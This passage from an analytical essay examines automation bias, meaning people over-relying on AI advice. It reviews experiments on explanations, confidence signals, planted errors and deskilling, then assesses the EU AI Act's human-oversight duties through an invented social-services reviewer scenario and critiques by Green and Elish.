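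One study asked people to solve mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance. A written path ("left, up, right") on the largest mazes was no better than no explanation. When the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion.

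On this account, a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of the error > effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues also paid 114 participants either 50 cents or one cent for each maze they solved correctly. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when more money was at stake.

A very reliable AI can remove a worker's reason to check its output, just as a trivial reward does. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a check that would catch any error is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate of pay and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI is wrong only once in 225 times, like the clearances in the invented example of 10,000 cases, a check at the higher rate is also worth about 0.2 cents. The worker decides whether to check, even though the patient or the victim may have far more at stake.

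The maze experiments also used explanations whose errors were easy to see, such as a line going through a wall. A language model may explain a wrong answer as plausibly as a right one. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested such explanations on people checking factual claims, with 16 people in each condition. The explanations improved accuracy overall, and people finished faster than when they read retrieved passages. But when an explanation was wrong, people who saw it did significantly worse than people who had no help.

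An explanation of a risk score could work like the highlighted path if it listed the answers behind the rating. An officer who knows that a man has made death threats would see the mistake at once if the screen showed "death threats: no" next to "low risk". But this wouldn't help with dangers that the form doesn't cover, and it would only help officers who already know the facts.

### When objecting creates work

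People may also be slower to report an error if reporting it means more work for them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether a figure for each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. Half only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

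The workers who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present the missed errors as a danger, and for many uses they are. These workers' overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the figure was wrong.

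The overall accuracy is a poor guide to how people would handle a risk score, because over half of the figures that counted towards it were wrong. If only one output in 100 were wrong, rejecting fewer correct outputs would raise accuracy much more, and the same reluctance to reject outputs could look like an improvement even as people missed more dangers. Real institutions often make objecting harder than agreeing. American federal probation officers need a supervisor's approval to change a risk level, and a Spanish officer who raises a rating creates extra patrols and reassessments for colleagues.

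Beck and colleagues suggest having one person decide whether an output is wrong and another correct it, so that the first has no reason to leave errors unreported. They didn't test this, and it would take a second person's time. It also wouldn't help much with errors the first person can't recognise. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

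A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference, although a bonus had helped in the maze task. Participants in that task earned a bonus for every right answer, and anyone could solve a maze with enough patience. Few of the online workers could expect to win the 75 pence, and more effort wouldn't help those who had misunderstood an accounting rule. Incentives probably help most when people already have the means to find the error but haven't tried.

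### A traffic light beside the advice

If people won't check everything, a system could tell them which parts to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in a second Lahore trial, described in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The investigators had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

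Half of the trial's design was the same for everyone: one group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and beside each recommendation a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three language models from different families had rated the recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the colour. The registered plan, as republished by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gave these rules:

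| Colour | Average confidence of the three models | Intended message |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Examine this critically |
| Orange | At or above the benchmark, but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | Standard AI warnings still apply |

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it was about 15 points on each. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

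The gain can't be compared directly with the 14 points that physicians lost to faulty advice in the first Lahore trial, because the scoring seems to have changed. According to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, the leading diagnosis was worth up to 18 points in the new trial, while a plausible alternative or a correct next step was worth one point. In the first trial the leading diagnosis was worth two points, so the new score depends far more on getting it right.

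The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure may have been misleading, because it came from standard tests, whereas the advice in the trial was wrong half the time. A hospital would face the same problem in a milder form if its patients were harder to diagnose than the test cases.

The larger question is what happens when the light is wrong. A red light on sound advice might lead a physician to reject it. A green or orange light on bad advice might reassure her more than the advice alone would have done. Suppose that a physician always catches an error marked red. Then

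share of wrong advice accepted = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

where *s* is the share of wrong advice that the light marks red, and *c* is the share of the remaining errors that she catches anyway. Suppose she catches half of all errors without a light, but only a fifth of the unmarked ones once she has a light to rely on. If the light marks 80% of errors, she accepts 16% of the wrong advice instead of 50%, a great improvement. If it marks only 30%, she accepts 56%, and she would have been better off without it. These numbers are invented, and the headline result doesn't show how much physicians relax when the light isn't red.

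The light may mark fewer errors in a real hospital than it did in the trial. The registered plan named Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the three raters, and GPT-5.1 was also the adviser. The investigators inserted the trial's errors into sound answers, and all three models might easily detect such errors. If GPT-5.1 misdiagnosed a patient itself, it might rate its own answer as sound, and the other two might make the same mistake for the same reasons. A fair test would use the adviser's own errors and report results separately for each colour.

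### Training, planted errors and accountability

Organisations often respond to over-reliance with a training course. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gave little reason to expect training to help, and neither Lahore trial can show how much it helps, because all the physicians in both had received some. Randomly assigning half of the participants to take the course would measure its effect at little cost.

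People may learn more from experiencing a system's failures than from being told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. This is direct evidence that such training reduces complacency, though from a very small group.

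Larger experiments have been less encouraging. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) gave people practice in finding an AI's weaknesses before they used it to detect fake reviews. Among its 234 participants, the practice reduced overall reliance on the AI but didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on it. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures wrong for half of their workers, but this had no effect on how those workers treated the next seven. The researchers didn't tell the workers about these errors, so many may never have noticed them. To teach people more than general suspicion, planted errors probably need to be mixed with correct outputs and followed by prompt feedback.

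The effect of planted errors may also wear off. It seemed to for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, once the AI got a task right after an obvious failure. If it does, an organisation would have to keep planting errors for as long as people use the system and would need a safe way to remove each one before anyone acted on it.

Making people answer for their decisions could give them a reason to check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier experiment with professional pilots, *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found no significant effect of accountability imposed by the researchers. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors,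 but they may have been more careful people anyway. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, so imposing accountability has less effect on them.

Accountability can also backfire if people can defend themselves by pointing to the score, as a judge might after releasing someone dangerous. She would have more reason to look beyond the score if a reviewer asked what evidence she had considered, not only whether she had followed the system. The reviewer needs enough authority to insist on an answer, which JPMorgan's risk managers seem to have lacked.

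### Whether people keep the skill

All of these remedies depend on the person being able to recognise an error by looking. Someone who rarely does the task unaided may lose that ability. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that getting worse at mental arithmetic is acceptable because calculators are highly reliable, but language models are not yet reliable enough to justify the same loss of skill in diagnosis or critical reasoning.

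The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

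| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is large enough to matter. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, about one in 17 patients examined had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found in the earlier period.

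But the study only observed what happened before and after AI was introduced, and other things changed too. The table shows that examinations rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and busier doctors may find less with or without AI. The last row shows that detection with AI was lower after its introduction than unaided detection had been before, although that gap could be chance. A heavier workload or healthier patients would explain both declines, as would a loss of skill if it also affected the aided examinations.

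Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and looked less actively when it was off. That habit might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would compare centres that adopt AI with similar centres that don't, track workload, and measure unaided detection again after a year or two.

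*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) had the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. It divided 78 professional video annotators into three equal groups. One worked without AI, one with a "restrained" AI that made few false suggestions, and one with a "zealous" AI designed to miss nothing. When the researchers removed the AI, annotators did worse for having used the restrained one. This suggests that the type of AI matters. People who work with a system that rarely raises false alarms get little practice in rejecting its suggestions, and they may learn to assume that whatever it leaves unmarked is clear.

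Having people decide before they see the AI's output might protect their skill, because they would keep practising the task. The experiments on this approach didn't test that, because they were far too short for anyone to lose a skill. An alternative that takes less effort is to turn the AI off for a random share of cases, which would also show whether people's unaided performance was getting worse.

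### Evidence from ordinary work

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took participants about 15 minutes, and the physicians in the second Lahore trial had a single session of about 75 minutes. People behave differently after months with the same screen, and these experiments were too short to show such changes. An officer who must enter her own rating before seeing the score may start typing "low" every time to get past the box. A red light that is often a false alarm may soon attract no more attention than any other alert.

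The colonoscopy study comes from ordinary clinical work, but it is evidence of a possible harm, not a remedy. No field trial seems to show that people miss fewer real harms over months of use when they decide before seeing the AI's output, get explanations or coloured signals, or split detection from correction. Many institutions, including courts and banks, hold people accountable, but without a comparison group no one can tell how much checking this produces.

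Of these methods, planting errors has been in daily use the longest. For many years, airports have inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and told screeners immediately afterwards whether they caught them. This shows that an organisation can plant test cases in live work without stopping it, and can measure misses that would otherwise stay hidden. But screeners search the images themselves, while a reviewer who sees "low risk" on a file has already been given an answer. The airports' experience doesn't show whether planted files would keep reviewers checking the files that AI has labelled low risk.

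## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight for many AI systems, although no method of making people check AI output has yet proved effective in long-term use. The Act also names automation bias as a danger, and it seems to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

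### Which systems, and from when

The oversight rule, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, migration, policing and access to public services. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

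Police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime are on the list. VioGén may still fall outside the rule, because it adds up preset points and so may not meet the Act's definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think the score of the German credit agency SCHUFA probably doesn't meet that definition. The law could therefore cover a machine-learning model but not a questionnaire that does the same job, although a wrong "low" rating from either is just as dangerous.

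A company can also exempt a listed system by declaring that it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a tool decisive even if it is only supposed to support a decision, and that no authority checks the declaration beforehand. This affects risk scores less than other tools, because systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption.

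The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Article 14 or of Article 26, which covers the organisations that use the systems. Neither article appears in the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

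The rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If VioGén counts as AI, Spanish police could use it until then without meeting Article 14, unless the ministry significantly redesigns it after December 2027.

### What the law asks of providers and deployers

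Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

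- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The second item requires the provider to make awareness possible, but it doesn't require people to rely on the system less.

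The strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities. The rule applies only when the system reports a match, so it doesn't require anyone to look again if a camera fails to recognise someone dangerous.

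The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines one. But deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and neither article limits how many cases one person may review.

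The 2026 amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### One reviewer with 200 cases a day

Suppose a city's social services department buys an AI system that scores requests for urgent help by how likely the family is to come to serious harm. Families with high scores get a visit and the rest get a letter. One reviewer has to confirm 200 scores a day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

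If the system performs like the one in the invented example of 10,000 cases, it flags 20 of the day's 200 cases and clears 180. About four of the families it clears each week will come to harm. If the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each flagged case, she uses half her day and has 80 seconds for each cleared one. Reviewing the cleared cases properly, at ten minutes each, would take 30 hours for each day's cases and require nearly four more full-time reviewers.

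The department could still produce evidence for every duty:

| Duty | What an inspector could see | What could be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A manual with accuracy figures, signed by the reviewer | She never learns which cleared families came to harm |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A yearly course and a warning on every screen | She clicks the warning away 200 times a day |
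| Interpret the output | A list of the factors behind each score | She has no time to compare the list with the file |
| Override the output | A button and a box for reasons | Writing the reasons takes ten minutes, as long as seven other cleared cases |
| Stop the system | A written procedure | Nobody has planned how to handle 200 unscored requests a day |
| Competence, training, authority and support | Certificates and a job description | She can't reduce her caseload |
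| Keep logs | Six months of records | Nobody compares them with later harms |

The course and the warning cost the least of these measures, and experiments give little reason to expect much from either. The law requires the department to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Some of the women killed in Spain died more than a year after their first assessment, so a department that kept its logs for only six months could delete the record of a wrong clearance before the harm occurred.

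This arrangement may well be illegal. The Act calls for *effective* oversight and *necessary* support, and 80 seconds per case is hard to reconcile with either. But an inspector who reads only the documents won't discover the problem. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough.

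### Whether anyone can prove awareness

Courts already establish states of mind, such as intent in a criminal trial, and awareness is also a state of mind, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be much harder to prove. A single wrong decision is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer can also accept a wrong score. An investigator needs many decisions to establish bias, ideally from an experiment, but recreating the department's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on the reviewer's decisions and what she was told about the bias.

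Time stamps would be strong evidence in the invented department, because nobody can read a long file in 80 seconds. They would be less useful in an office with a lighter caseload, where a file may be open for ten minutes but read for only one.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that an investigator often can't say what the unbiased decision would have been. They discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but a human overseer might still judge the process fair. This problem is smaller for cleared cases, since an investigator can check whether the family came to harm.

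A provider might also read the duty as requiring only a printed notice. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading, arguing that Article 14 demands effective oversight and that a notice that changes nothing doesn't contribute to it. Their interpretation is reasonable, but no court can have applied it yet because the duty is not in force. They also warn that a provider afraid of fines could express doubt about every output, which would encourage reviewers to reject sound ones and harm the deployer and the families.

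The law also mentions automation bias only in the article on providers, when it should mention it for deployers too, since they decide the workload. A provider may have designed a good screen for its scoring system without knowing that one person would confirm 200 scores a day on it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty to counter the bias, because "necessary" training and support should include whatever does so.

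Families may have a better argument under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be such a decision if it is decisive in the lender's choice, even though a person at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a deployer could meet Articles 14 and 26 and still make automated decisions. A family refused help after an 80-second review could try this argument without proving anything about the reviewer's state of mind.

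*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised the bias. Much therefore depends on technical standards and official guidance. A company that follows one of the EU's "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

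The 2026 amendment requires the Commission's guidelines to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as the provider's in Article 14. It sets no date for that part, though the legislators asked for support "in due time". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. It refers to the June 2024 text, but the article hasn't changed since then. Guidance of this kind would help most if it called for figures from deployers, such as the time available per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, because these are much harder to fake than a training certificate.

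### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Some critics think that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. In the invented department, the city council might have refused to let software alone decide which families get a visit. It approves the system because a reviewer confirms every score, but she spends 80 seconds on each case, which does little to justify the council's confidence.

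Green's first step is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm, because a few of the American bail judges improved on the score. But most did not, so a legislator can't assume that a person with the power to override an algorithm will use that power well.

The second step depends on what would happen without the rule. If the council would otherwise have rejected the system, the reviewer has made a bad decision possible. If it would have bought the system anyway and employed no reviewer, even a hurried reviewer may catch some errors. Green's criticism is therefore most convincing for new uses that the public would not otherwise accept, and less convincing where an agency already relies on a score.

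The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in the reviewer's position to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the plant running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error". Elish argues that the designers and managers had created the conditions that made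 the operators' mistakes easy to make.

If a cleared family came to harm, investigators would find the reviewer's name on the file and a time stamp showing that she closed it after 80 seconds. This evidence could prove that the department's oversight was a sham, but it could just as easily make her look negligent. Their conclusion would probably depend on whether they examined one file or the whole day's work.

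Elish chose famous accidents, so her account shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. Blame doesn't always fall on the person nearest the decision. After Stefany González Escarraman's death, for example, a Spanish court held the state responsible for the poor risk assessment. Elish's account better fits another case she discusses, in which a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

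### Better uses for human judgement

As a remedy, Green (2021) proposed in an earlier version of his paper that institutions be made responsible instead of lone reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval.

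The AI Act does part of what Green proposes. Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems, and many must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand. That assessment has to describe the human oversight, but it doesn't have to show that the oversight works, and no public vote follows. Green's proposal would require both the evidence and the vote. However, a council can approve a system as carelessly as a reviewer can confirm a score, and JPMorgan's risk model also had a committee's approval. The evidence is probably the more valuable requirement, because outsiders can check it.

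The department could get such evidence before it relied on the reviewer. It could mix 100 old cases that the system would have wrongly cleared into her normal queue, at the normal pace, and count how many she catches. If she catches ten, her true catch rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. The council would then know that her review leaves most of the system's wrong clearances uncorrected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will impose the cost on every high-risk system. For this department, the test would be inexpensive and would take two weeks at ten planted cases a day.

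The test could also show whether she should look at every case. In the half-day she has for cleared cases, she could skim all 180 or check 24 of them properly at ten minutes each. If a proper check catches every miss, checking 24 cases at random would find about 13% of the misses. Skimming found 10% in the test above, which is too close to 13% to show which method is better.

Article 14 would allow this, since outside biometric identification it doesn't require a person to review each output. The GDPR makes it harder, because the 156 families whose cases nobody opened would have received a purely automated decision. Unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applied, the department would have a legal reason to make someone click on every file, even if that protected fewer families.

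People can also do useful work without reviewing every score. A reviewer who sees one file at a time will rarely notice that a software update has stopped the system from counting past injuries. A manager who sees the weekly totals might notice a sudden fall in high scores, and could use the power to stop the system before the error affected thousands of families. This requires a workable fallback, because the manager will hesitate to stop the system if that means no family gets a visit.

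Appeals bring in information that a second look at the same file can't. Luz, in Spain, received a much higher rating once she had a specialist lawyer. An official who hears ten appeals a day has 48 minutes for each and can question someone who knows the facts. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to help decide about them. Even so, a family that receives a reassuring letter may see no reason to object, and the families in most danger may be the least able to appeal.
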